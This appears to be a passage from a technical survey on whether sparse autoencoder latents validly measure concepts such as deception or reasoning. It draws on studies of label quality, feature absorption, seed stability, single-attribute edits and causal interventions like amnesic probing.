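Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested single latents. Like earlier studies that had found "reasoning features", they compared each latent's values on reasoning text and on other text, using step-by-step solutions to problems and ordinary web text. They kept the 100 latents whose values differed most, and repeated this in 22 configurations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. Here too the label "reasoning" came from the source of the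 text, and step-by-step solutions contain a lot of phrases like "wait", "let's break down" and "we are given".

For each latent, Ma and colleagues found the words and short phrases that activated it most strongly, and inserted a few of them into web text. This should make little difference to a latent that tracks reasoning. In each configuration, between 45% and 90% of the latents became noticeably more active. Those percentages include effects as small as 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations, and they classified each latent by its strongest result from several ways of inserting words. In the 14 configurations they report most fully, 23 to 66 of the 100 latents showed effects of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

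A harder test covered 248 of the latents that did not respond to inserted words. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, guessed what each latent was detecting and wrote text that fitted the guess but contained no reasoning. It also paraphrased the reasoning passages that activated the latent, changing the wording but keeping the argument. Text without reasoning counted as a false alarm if the latent's activation reached half of its highest value on the original passages, and a paraphrase counted as a miss if the activation stayed below 5% of that value. The model had ten rounds to find three of each. From all this evidence, it classified none of the 248 latents as genuine reasoning features.

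This is good evidence against calling these latents "reasoning" latents, but the test is severe because it looks for counterexamples without measuring how common they are. A latent that correctly classified 95% of ordinary texts might also fail. The same language model produced both the counterexamples and the verdict. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single latents chosen by this kind of comparison, and accept that information about reasoning may be spread over many latents.

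They also suggest why an SAE might capture the words rather than the reasoning. As an earlier example showed, the sparsity penalty removes anything that appears along its own direction with a strength below $\lambda/2$. Let $\lambda = 0.2$, so the limit is 0.1. A word like "wait" that adds 0.3 along one direction survives, reduced to 0.2. Because reasoning can take many forms, suppose its contribution has a total strength of 1 but spreads evenly over 400 directions. Each direction then gets only 0.05, so the penalty removes the whole contribution, even though its total strength is more than three times that of the word. If the strengths vary randomly between directions, as Ma and colleagues assume, their formula still limits the surviving share of the squared strength to about 5%. This calculation applies to an idealised SAE with directions fixed in advance. A real one might learn separate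 latents for common patterns of reasoning.

### Labels that are too broad, too easy or wrong

A latent and a label can cover the same subject at different levels of detail. Suppose 500 of 1,000 texts have the label "fraud", of which 300 are about false invoices and 200 about stolen identities. A latent that detects false invoices perfectly will miss the other 200 and get 80% accuracy, even though it makes no errors on the narrower concept. In a real SAE, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for those starting with a lower-case l. Each looks mediocre when tested against the label "starts with L", but together they do much better. Broad labels can also hide distinctions we care about. Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, points out that compassion and outrage both count as negative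 sentiment.

Negative examples are often too easy. If the negative examples for "surgeon" are biographies of lawyers and photographers, a latent for medicine will pass as a latent for surgeons. Pita distinguishes detecting a construct from telling it apart from similar ones, and illustrates this with an imaginary cave inscription about three people who died there. A robot reads it as a warning because of its words about death. A boy reads it as a tribute because it asks for the names of the dead to be followed and never tells the reader to turn back. Both readings fit the vocabulary, and a test set of only warnings and shopping lists could not distinguish between them.

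In a study that Pita cites, R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on pairs in which the second sentence shares most of its words with the first but does not follow from it. The models' accuracy dropped below 10%, while guessing would give 50%. The models had learned to look for shared words, which had rarely led to wrong answers on the ordinary examples.

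Annotators also make mistakes, even when they agree. Bean and colleagues had two experts independently review 46 of the benchmark papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Low agreement is at least a sign that labels may be wrong. In another study that Pita describes, people and ChatGPT read transcripts of speed dates and rated how attracted the daters were to each other. Their ratings correlated with each other at 0.21 to 0.35, but at only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both took negative phrasing to mean rejection, but in these conversations it weakly predicted attraction. A latent for negation could score well against such labels as a measure of rejection, and adding annotators who shared the assumption would only make the result look more reliable.

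The names of latents can be circular in a similar way. SAEBench's version of automated interpretation tests each description on 14 new passages, of which ten are random and four activate the latent. Those four are chosen for high activation, much like the passages used to write the description. If the original passages were all role-play, the new four probably will be too, so the test can't show whether "people deceiving each other" is a better name than "role-play". The score is also easy to overrate, because a judge who said that none of the passages activated the latent would be right about ten of the 14, or 71%.

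### Gaps in a latent when the label is clear

A latent can disagree with a label even when the label is correct. Chanin and colleagues studied the first letters of words, which can be labeled unambiguously. One latent in a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B responds to words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It activated on most of these words but not on "short", although a linear probe could read the first letter of "short" from the same activation and the model could spell the word.

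Another latent, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead and had absorbed the function of the "starts with S" latent for this word. Its direction leans slightly towards the probe's direction for the letter S, with a cosine similarity of 0.12. That is about a fifth of the main latent's similarity, but the "short" latent was about five times as active on this word, so it added about as much of the S direction. When Chanin and colleagues set its activation to zero, the model became much less likely to answer "S". Setting it to zero had little effect when they had first removed the part of the latent's direction that lies along the probe's.

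The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions, and each appears with strength 1 when the word is "short". Two latents, each with value 1, would incur a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions, with value $\sqrt{2}$, reconstructs the same activation with a penalty of $1.41\lambda$. The SAE therefore lowers its loss by leaving the general latent off whenever the specific one is on. In a toy model with four planted features, Chanin and colleagues' SAE learned all four correctly when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another, absorption affected only those two.

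*A is for Absorption* reports absorption in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, with more in wider and sparser SAEs. No SAE had first-letter latents that matched the linear probe. The paper's measure counts absorption only when the main latents are completely off and a single other latent clearly takes over, so it probably underestimates the problem. SAEBench's version also counts partial absorption and absorption shared among several latents. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the first-letter test to families of concepts.

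The latent misses "short" every time, so its absorption errors don't average out over enough text. Someone who saw only its F1 score of 0.81 might mistake it for a slightly noisy detector, whose errors would. The same fault would be harder to discover in a deception latent, because "deceptive" is a more debatable label. If the latent missed a text labeled deceptive, a researcher couldn't easily tell whether the latent had a gap or the annotators had mislabeled the text.

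### Changing one attribute at a time

All these comparisons use texts that differ in many ways at once. A more direct test is to change only the concept, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the latent changes. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to SAEs trained on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. It uses photographs of birds annotated with 312 attributes, such as leg colour or breast pattern, and everyday scenes annotated with 80 types of object.

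They began by matching latents to labels. For each attribute, they treated every latent as either on or off and looked for the latent with the best F1 score. Since an SAE may split an attribute, they also built small groups of latents:

1. Choose the latent that best picks out the images with the attribute, giving more weight to avoiding false alarms than to finding every case.
2. Set aside the images in which that latent is active, and choose the latent that best picks out the remaining cases.
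3. Stop when another latent no longer improves the group's F1 score, or when the group has three latents.

A group of latents counts as active if any latent in it is active. Groups matched the labels better than single latents did, but much worse than linear probes on the original activations. So the information was decodable, but only part of it appeared in individual latents or small groups. Requiring only one active latent suits an attribute that the SAE has split into several kinds, but not Klotz and colleagues' own example of a striped belly. The SAE splits that concept into a latent for stripes and a latent for bellies, and both must be active together to indicate a striped belly.

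To test the matches, the researchers used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute. In the bird pairs, a plain breast might become spotted while the rest of the bird, its pose and the background stay the same. In the scene pairs, the generator removed one type of object, such as an umbrella. After checks, 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs remained.

The perturbation score, which they call TAPAScore, is

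$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}.$$

$\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the share of pairs in which the group matched to the attribute the edit adds switches on, minus the share in which it switches off. $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same difference for the removed attribute, and should be negative. If the "spotted" group switches on in 60% of pairs and off in 10%, $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is 0.5. If the "plain" group switches on in 10% and off in 40%, $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is −0.3, and the score is 0.8. The highest possible score is 2 for the birds and 1 for the scenes, where the edit adds nothing.

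As controls, Klotz and colleagues used an SAE with untrained weights and a set of random activations. Both matched the labels clearly less well than the trained SAEs, and their perturbation scores fell almost to zero. Three existing measures of SAE quality did not consistently separate the conditions, and one was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. The untrained SAE's match with the labels also improved steadily as it grew from 128 to 4,096 latents, because there were more latents to choose from. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the untrained SAE's match when they compare dictionaries of different sizes.

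Even after this correction, dictionaries that matched the labels better did not always respond better to edits. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's activations for the birds, the match with the labels rose with dictionary size up to 2,048 latents, but the perturbation score peaked in small dictionaries and then fell sharply. Choosing by the labels alone would have selected one of the worst dictionaries for responding to the attributes themselves.

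One possible explanation is that larger dictionaries have latents for particular species. If most birds of some species have spotted breasts, a latent for that species will match the label "spotted breast", but it won't activate when someone paints spots on a different bird. Subtracting the untrained SAE's match wouldn't remove this effect, because an untrained SAE has few latents that track species well. Klotz and colleagues show a similar case among the scenes. The four pictures that most strongly activated the latent matched to "sports ball" were all about tennis, and one contained no visible ball.

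For the scenes, the perturbation score of most types of SAE trained on CLIP also fell in the largest dictionaries, while the match stayed steady or improved. But JumpReLU SAEs were fairly stable on the birds, Matryoshka SAEs kept improving on the scenes up to 2,048 latents, and the declines were milder with DINOv2. The two scores correlated positively across all the SAEs trained on birds, but across those trained on scenes the correlation was close to zero for groups of latents and negative for single latents.

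Single-attribute edits come much closer than labels to the causal account of validity, under which differences in the attribute must produce differences in the score. That account doesn't require the latent to respond only to that attribute, so Klotz and colleagues also checked the groups matched to attributes that an edit hadn't changed. These groups switched on or off in 12% of cases for the scenes and 21% for the birds. They describe these rates as low, but the rate for birds is about one case in five.

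The method depends on the edits being clean. The researchers rechecked a sample of bird pairs that had passed their automatic filter, without knowing which pairs the filter had flagged, and rejected 10.7%. They discarded 36% of the scene pairs that passed the filter and inspected every pair they kept. An edit can also leave traces that people don't notice. In the bird pairs, a trace that tends to switch all the groups on would raise both terms of the score and largely cancel out. The scene edits only remove objects, so a trace that switches groups off would not cancel out.

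Faults in the labels also affect this method, because the labels determine which latents belong to each group. Faulty labels can cause the edits to test the wrong latents, and the edits never test a good latent for an attribute that nobody annotated.

The alibi test suggested earlier applies this kind of edit to deception. Changing a sentence about where the speaker was is easier than repainting a bird, but the change can introduce other differences, such as a mention of a crime, and someone still has to decide whether the edited text is deceptive.

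### Why researchers still need labels

Human annotation is the only reference that researchers with different models and SAEs all share. A name like "deception" takes its meaning from how people use the word, so testing whether the name fits ultimately depends on human judgement. This is true even of methods that seem to avoid labels. Ma and colleagues used a language model to decide which generated texts contained reasoning, but that model had learned the word from people. Klotz and colleagues had four members of their own team sort the edited pictures.

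Poor labels can also make good latents look bad. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect latent will agree with only 90% of them. Poor labels explain some of the apparent failures in Klotz and colleagues' study. A group matched to striped breasts responded to a bird whose breast was visibly striped but labeled otherwise. A group matched to orange upperparts responded to birds that were orange underneath, so it was tracking orange plumage quite well, but its label was too narrow. Psychologists can estimate how much random label errors lower a correlation. Errors that follow a pattern are a bigger problem, because a latent that follows the same pattern will score higher than it should.

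Neither a high nor a low score against labels therefore settles whether a latent is named correctly, but better labels would make the scores more informative. Li and colleagues recommend collecting clear positive, clear negative and borderline cases before testing a measure, and having experts examine which cues drive its scores. They also cite work that treats disagreement between annotators as information. For example, if half the annotators call a white lie deceptive, a middling value for the latent may be accurate.

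Pita suggests splitting a concept label into the parts that a theory specifies, citing a passage of text as evidence for each part, and stating an explicit rule for combining them. For deception, annotators could mark separately whether a statement is false, whether the speaker believes it, and whether the speaker wants the listener to believe it. An honest mistake and a line in a play would be marked differently from a lie, even if all three statements are false. Researchers could then check a latent against the annotations for each part.

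## Whether features agree across training runs and methods

Random errors in a latent lower its correlation with the labels, just as random errors in the labels do. Psychologists describe both kinds of error with a reliability coefficient. If a score has a reliability of 0.8, 80% of its variance is consistent across repeated measurements, and the rest is random error.

If the random errors in two measures are unrelated, then

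$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_z\,\rho_y},$$

where $\rho_z$ and $\rho_y$ are the reliabilities of the latent and the labels, and $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation they would have without random error. With a true correlation of 0.9 and reliabilities of 0.8 for the latent and 0.7 for the labels, the observed correlation is 0.67. Psychologists call this effect attenuation. A researcher who took the 0.67 at face value would underrate the latent, since even a perfect one could reach only 0.75 here.

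Dividing 0.67 by 0.75 recovers the 0.9, but only if the latent and the annotators don't tend to make the same mistakes.

To estimate a latent's reliability, we have to decide what counts as repeating the measurement. Rerunning the SAE on the same activation is uninformative, so we have to change something that shouldn't matter, such as the random initialization, the dictionary size or the exact wording of the text.

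### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

A nomological network predicts that measures of one construct will agree, but two measures can also agree because they use the same method. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed a way to distinguish these two sources of agreement. They describe reliability as agreement between two very similar methods of measuring a trait, and validity as agreement between two very different ones.

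One of their examples comes from a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated each other's character and took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. Ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with the test's measure of courtesy. The ratings probably reflected how much the children liked each other.

Campbell and Fiske's remedy is to measure several traits by several methods and put all the correlations in one table. The table below uses invented numbers for deception (D), fiction (F) and negative sentiment (N), each measured by an SAE latent, a linear probe and human ratings. Reliabilities are in parentheses, and correlations between different measures of the same trait are in bold.

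| | Latent D | Latent F | Latent N | Probe D | Probe F | Probe N | Human D | Human F | Human N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent D | (.80) | | | | | | | | |
| Latent F | .30 | (.85) | | | | | | | |
| Latent N | .25 | .10 | (.85) | | | | | | |
| Probe D | **.70** | .22 | .18 | (.90) | | | | | |
| Probe F | .22 | **.75** | .08 | .30 | (.90) | | | | |
| Probe N | .18 | .08 | **.72** | .25 | .10 | (.90) | | | |
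| Human D | **.67** | .20 | .16 | **.66** | .21 | .17 | (.70) | | |
| Human F | .20 | **.74** | .07 | .21 | **.78** | .07 | .26 | (.90) | |
| Human N | .16 | .07 | **.68** | .17 | .07 | **.72** | .22 | .09 | (.80) |

This pattern would support the name "deception", because it meets all four of Campbell and Fiske's requirements:

1. The deception latent correlates substantially with the other measures of deception, at 0.70 and 0.67.
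2. Those correlations are higher than its correlations with other traits measured by other methods, such as 0.20 with human ratings of fiction.
3. They are also higher than its correlations with other latents, 0.30 and 0.25.
4. The traits are related in the same way whichever methods we use. Deception always goes with fiction a little more than with negative sentiment, and fiction and negative sentiment are almost unrelated.

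The correlations would look different if they came from a shared method. If all the latents and probes responded to how vivid the writing is, for example, the deception latent might correlate 0.68 with the fiction latent, 0.62 with the deception probe and 0.58 with the fiction probe, but only 0.22 with human ratings of deception and 0.24 with human ratings of fiction. Every reliability could still be 0.9. A researcher who looked only at the 0.62 correlation would report that two methods agree about deception, although both methods use the same activations.

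Researchers have published matrices like this for other measures of text. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compares two ways of extracting psychological traits from online posts. The two methods' trait profiles for the same post correlate 0.71 on average. But across posts, their scores for the same trait correlate only 0.06, hardly more than their scores for different traits. The paper attributes this to differences in calibration, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a correlation doesn't change when one method uses a different scale or starting point. The profiles may agree mainly because both methods give some traits high scores in nearly every post.

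The matrix in *EviDial* (2026), a study of predicting depression from dialogue, looks much better. Correlations average 0.74 for the same symptom across methods and 0.31 for different symptoms within a method. The paper warns that these figures don't establish construct validity by themselves.

Automated interpretation can itself produce agreement. *Sparse Autoencoders as Implicit Diversification Regularisers for Cross-Sectional Cryptocurrency Returns* (2026) applied one automated labelling procedure to factors from an SAE, two other trained methods and random projections. The labeller's average confidence was 0.81 or 0.82 for all four, and 88% to 97% of the labels for each were about momentum, volatility or liquidity. If two dictionaries both contain a latent labelled "deception", the match may likewise come from the labeller.

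### Training again from another seed

SAE training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on a layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the seed.

Latents have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to pair each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, maximizing the average cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder weights and once with the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. When they trained seven more SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE had no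 counterpart in the other eight. In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents each shared only 30%.

This is still far more agreement than chance would produce. The closest of 32,768 random directions in Pythia's 768 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with a given latent. Some unshared latents are still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting its activity. Its partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to fragments of words. Finding no deception latent in one SAE is therefore weak evidence that another SAE would not have one.

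SAEs can also agree because they were trained with the same random seed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same seed for every SAE in GemmaScope, the collection that supplied some of the deception latents in the party-game study. Finding similar latents in two of those SAEs is therefore not an independent replication.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, are more optimistic. For TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M, matched latents from different training runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.80. The average was 0.96 for the latents that activated most often and 0.51 for the rarest, so if deception is rare in the training text, a latent for it is likely to be among the less consistent ones. A language model also rated the similarity of the matched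 latents' automated descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with the most similar directions averaged 8.3 and those with the least similar averaged 1.7, so latents with similar directions usually had similar descriptions.

Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than ReLU SAEs, whereas Paulo and Belrose found the opposite. Song and colleagues chose the settings for each type that gave the most agreement, which may explain part of the difference. They also reported average similarity, which can reach 0.80 even when many individual pairs fall below 0.7.

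Two dictionaries can have similar benchmark scores and still contain different latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with others trained on 500 million. Scores for reconstruction and single-latent probing came close to the 500-million-token scores with far less data. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, however, only 2% of latents met Paulo and Belrose's standard at 5 million tokens, and 29% did at 50 million. One latent for medical topics was paired with one that responded to mathematics and computer code.

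Even these figures may overstate the agreement between runs. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same index number in both dictionaries. Each dictionary has thousands of latents, so this would be very unlikely unless the runs had started from the same weights.

### Larger dictionaries and latents that come apart

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) varied dictionary size instead of the seed. It used eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones to see whether reconstruction improved.

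Adding latents with no close match in the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstruction, so they carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. For example, the 1,536-latent SAE had a latent for the phrase "make sure", while the nearest latents in the 768-latent SAE had cosine similarities of about 0.3 with it. Adding latents that did have a close match tended to make reconstruction worse, because the combined SAE then counted the same information twice. These latents helped only when they replaced their counterparts in the smaller SAE.

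Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several smaller-SAE latents at once. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of coloured shapes. Three colours and three shapes need six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, so only one is active at a time. The sparsity penalty is lower for the second arrangement, even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

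To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used an average of four to rebuild each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. They then gave a language model descriptions of a latent's parts and had it pick the original latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

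The test was easy because the four wrong answers were random latents, and the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. So these results don't show that large-SAE latents are only combinations of simpler ones, but they weaken the idea that a bigger dictionary brings us closer to one final list of features. A small SAE might have a latent for lying in general, while a larger one has separate latents for lying spouses and lying spies. A researcher who tested only the latent labelled "deception" in each would be measuring concepts of different breadth.

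### Small changes to the text

Psychologists sometimes check a test's reliability by comparing it with a second version that uses different but equivalent questions. A similar check for a latent is to reword the text without changing its meaning. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, did this by having a language model replace one word with a synonym. In five combinations of model and SAE, only 66% to 73% of the most active latents stayed the same. None of the individual latents they tracked switched on or off, but they had chosen latents with especially high or low values, which a small disturbance is less likely to push across the threshold.

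They also searched for the single-token edits that would disrupt the latents most. In most settings, these edits changed the state of over 60% of the chosen latents, and they switched off about 90% of the active ones. The edits barely affected linear probes for the text's general subject or sentiment, as the share of texts the probes missed rose by at most 4.5 percentage points.

This would be a serious problem for anyone using a latent to monitor people who want to avoid detection. But the comparison with probes is uneven because the search targeted the latents, and a search that targeted a probe might have made it fail too. Changing a word can also remove the specific thing a narrow latent detects while leaving the overall subject intact, in which case the latent should switch off.

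In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) studied whole sets of active latents. If latents correspond to properties, those active for "shovel" should stay active for "yellow shovel", and others should become active for the colour. They placed 200 nouns in sentences such as "This is a shovel", added up to five adjectives and recorded the active latents at the noun. The adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of the latents that had been active without them, and adding more adjectives switched off more latents.

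In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, so the model may already have processed that information. Most of these were close to zero at the noun rather than strongly negative, which suggests that the model had stopped carrying the information there rather than actively suppressing it. Some losses may be correct, since a latent for nouns that directly follow "a" should switch off when "yellow" comes in between. Lost latents had slightly lower interpretability scores than those that stayed active, so some may track properties that are hard to put into words.

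Bolik and colleagues also compared the sets with human judgements of how typical something is of its category. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, but the overlap between the latents for "bird" and for each species was almost unrelated to such ratings. Ordinary activations also matched the ratings poorly, so the mismatch may come from the language model rather than the SAE.

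### Different maps of the same activations

Several researchers reply that two dictionaries can differ and both be valid. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, takes this view of SAEs whose directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.35 across seeds. The rotated weekday circle is an exact example, since four latents rebuild the days perfectly at any rotation. Song and colleagues found another example when they gave SAEs 160 latents for 80 planted features. Each dictionary matched the planted features with an average similarity of 0.95, but two dictionaries matched each other at only 0.77 because their surplus latents had learned different features.

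*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* offers evidence that something similar happens in real models. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. The unstable directions from different runs lay largely in the same subspace. In an artificial test with 20 planted features confined to a plane, SAEs also found the plane consistently but not the individual features.

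This reply needs a criterion for when two descriptions are equivalent, or any disagreement could count as a difference of perspective. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two explanations of whole algorithms are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. A simple counterpart for SAEs is to check whether a linear reader can predict the values of one dictionary's latents from those of the other on new texts.

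If two dictionaries preserve the same information, that supports the decodability claim. But the measurement claim is about a particular latent. If one SAE has a deception latent and another has none, both may be good descriptions. If both have a latent labeled "deception" and the two latents rank the same texts very differently, at least one of the labels is wrong.

### Stable latents and better training

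Another reply is that researchers can trust the latents that do recur, since a latent that appears in nearly every run probably isn't an accident of the starting weights. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random groups of stable and unstable latents, making the unstable groups four times as large to compensate for their lower activity. Removing the stable latents still damaged both reconstruction and the model's predictions much more. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents, whose descriptions were more often about phrases and broader meanings.

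A latent that appears in every training run may still have the wrong name. The latent for words starting with S doesn't fire on "short" because leaving it out lowers the sparsity penalty. Every training run has the same penalty, so a second SAE could easily repeat the mistake. Selecting stable latents also favours common ones, so it may leave out rare concepts that matter for safety.

Newer methods can raise agreement between runs or predict it. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of latents are stable when 64 are active at a time, 56% at 128 and almost none at 256. Statistics from a single run, including how crowded a latent's neighbourhood is, predict with an AUC of 0.87 which latents will be stable. The method in *Beyond SAEs* (2026) searches for a sparse code separately for each activation, where an SAE encoder uses a single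 weighted sum. It recovers planted features almost perfectly, and its runs on real activations agree more than those of existing SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many runs and built a new SAE from the most stable ones, with no apparent loss in reconstruction.

These are improvements in reliability, which limits how well a latent can measure anything. But it is easy to increase agreement without improving validity. For example, two SAEs with the same frozen random decoder would have identical directions without having learned any of them.

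### Why unlike methods are better evidence

Suppose 20% of the variation in a latent comes from deception, 60% from sinister vocabulary and 20% from accidents of training, and that these three sources are unrelated in the texts we use. A retrained latent with the same mixture would correlate 0.80 with the first. This correlation is the latent's reliability, and three-quarters of it comes from vocabulary. Training a hundred more SAEs would estimate the 0.80 more precisely but wouldn't show what the latents have in common.

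Human ratings that get 60% of their variation from deception and none from vocabulary would have a correlation of $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.6}$, or about 0.35, with the latent. Vocabulary no longer contributes because it doesn't affect the ratings. Agreement between seeds can therefore be high even if the latent's name is wrong, but high agreement with these raters would be hard to explain unless both the latent and the raters were responding to deception.

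Campbell and Fiske point out that two methods can be more or less independent. Human raters read the same words as the model, and sinister vocabulary may sway them too. If 40% of the variation in their ratings came from deception and 30% from vocabulary, the correlation with the latent would rise to about 0.71, mostly because of the vocabulary. Checking each statement against a record of what the speaker knew would be more independent, because it doesn't depend on the model's activations or on how sinister the text sounds.

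## Whether the model uses the feature

A deception latent could match a perfect record of what every speaker knew and still have no effect on what the model writes. To test the representation claim, researchers have to change the latent while the model runs and see what happens to the output.

### Ablation, steering and patching

Ablation subtracts a latent's contribution from the activation:

$$\tilde{x} = x - z_i\,d_i.$$

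Subtracting a latent's contribution leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. If the output changes, the model's response to that text depended on the contribution. If it doesn't, the model may have the same information elsewhere, or the latent may have been inactive, leaving nothing to subtract.

Steering adds the latent's direction whether or not the text would have activated it:

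$$x' = x + \alpha\,m_i\,d_i.$$

Here $m_i$ is a high value that the latent reaches on ordinary text, and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. Steering shows how the later layers respond to the direction, but they may respond strongly to a direction that plays little part in the model's normal processing.

Patching replaces an activation, or the values of a few latents, with those from another text. Suppose the sentence "I was at home all evening" appears in two stories and is a lie in only one of them. A researcher could copy the deception latent's value from the lying version into the honest one. If the model then becomes more likely to write that a witness contradicts the speaker, the latent carries some difference between the stories that affects the model's output. The more closely the stories match in other respects, the more precisely this test identifies that difference.

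Harding's use criterion requires an intervention that removes information about the property, leaves other information intact, and harms the output in a way that fits the property. Researchers arrived at these requirements gradually.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) ran an early large test in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe to predict a grammatical property from BERT's final activation for each word, then removed the directions that the probe relied on. They repeated this until no new probe could do better than always guessing the most common class. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word, compared with 94% before any removal. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

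| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest class) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% (11%) | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 90% (13%) | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92% (32%) | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Named entity | 94% (86%) | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94% | 94% |
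| End of phrase | 83% (59%) | 22 | 94% | 94% |

A probe can read phrase boundaries from these activations quite well, but removing that information did not harm word prediction. Removing part-of-speech information did much more harm than removing random directions, so the final step of word prediction seems to depend on it. The drop to 7% for grammatical relations is harder to interpret, because removing a random 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations did almost as much harm.

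In this experiment, BERT's input included the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 57.7% before any information was removed. Removing the information about phrase ends lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions. Whether a model uses a property can therefore depend on the task, even at the same layer.

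### Complete and selective interventions

A drop in accuracy is hard to interpret if the intervention also damaged other information, and the absence of a drop is hard to interpret if the intervention left some of the target information behind. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) score interventions on both problems. They train separate "validation" probes, which are not used in the intervention, and compare the probes' predictions before and after it.

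Completeness measures how close the prediction for the target property comes to the intended one. Selectivity measures how little the predictions for other properties move:

$$\text{completeness} = 1 - \delta(\hat{P}, P^*), \qquad \text{selectivity} = 1 - \frac{\delta(P_{\text{after}}, P_{\text{before}})}{m}.$$

$\hat{P}$ is the probe's prediction for the target property after the intervention, $P^*$ is the intended prediction, $\delta$ is the distance between two sets of probabilities, and $m$ is the largest possible change. If an intervention is meant to make a singular subject plural and the probe's probability for "plural" is then 0.9, completeness is 0.9. If the probability that some other noun is plural falls from 0.8 to 0.6, selectivity is $1 - 0.2/0.8 = 0.75$. For interventions that erase a property, the intended prediction is complete uncertainty, and the formula is slightly different.

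Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT with sentences like "The boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb should agree with "boy" and not "keys". In the final layer, the erasing method from amnesic probing had a completeness of 0.33 and a selectivity of 0.78. A method that used the same classifiers to switch the subject's number instead of erasing it had a completeness of 1.00 and a selectivity of 0.72. Three non-linear methods changed the target fairly thoroughly, but their selectivity was below 0.40.

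One explanation for erasure's poor result is that the subject of an English sentence always has a grammatical number, so erased activations may be unlike any that the model or the validation probes have processed. Some of the low score may therefore come from probe errors. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same scores to newer models and reports perfect completeness for its own method. But even a perfect score shows only that another probe's output changed as intended.

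Ablating an SAE latent avoids part of this problem, since most latents are zero on most texts. But it usually leaves much of the concept in place. In the earlier example of a hundred latents that together carry deception, ablating one active latent lowers a deceptive text's score from 2.0 to 1.9. The model's behaviour would hardly change, even if it depended entirely on deception.

### A truth probe split into latents

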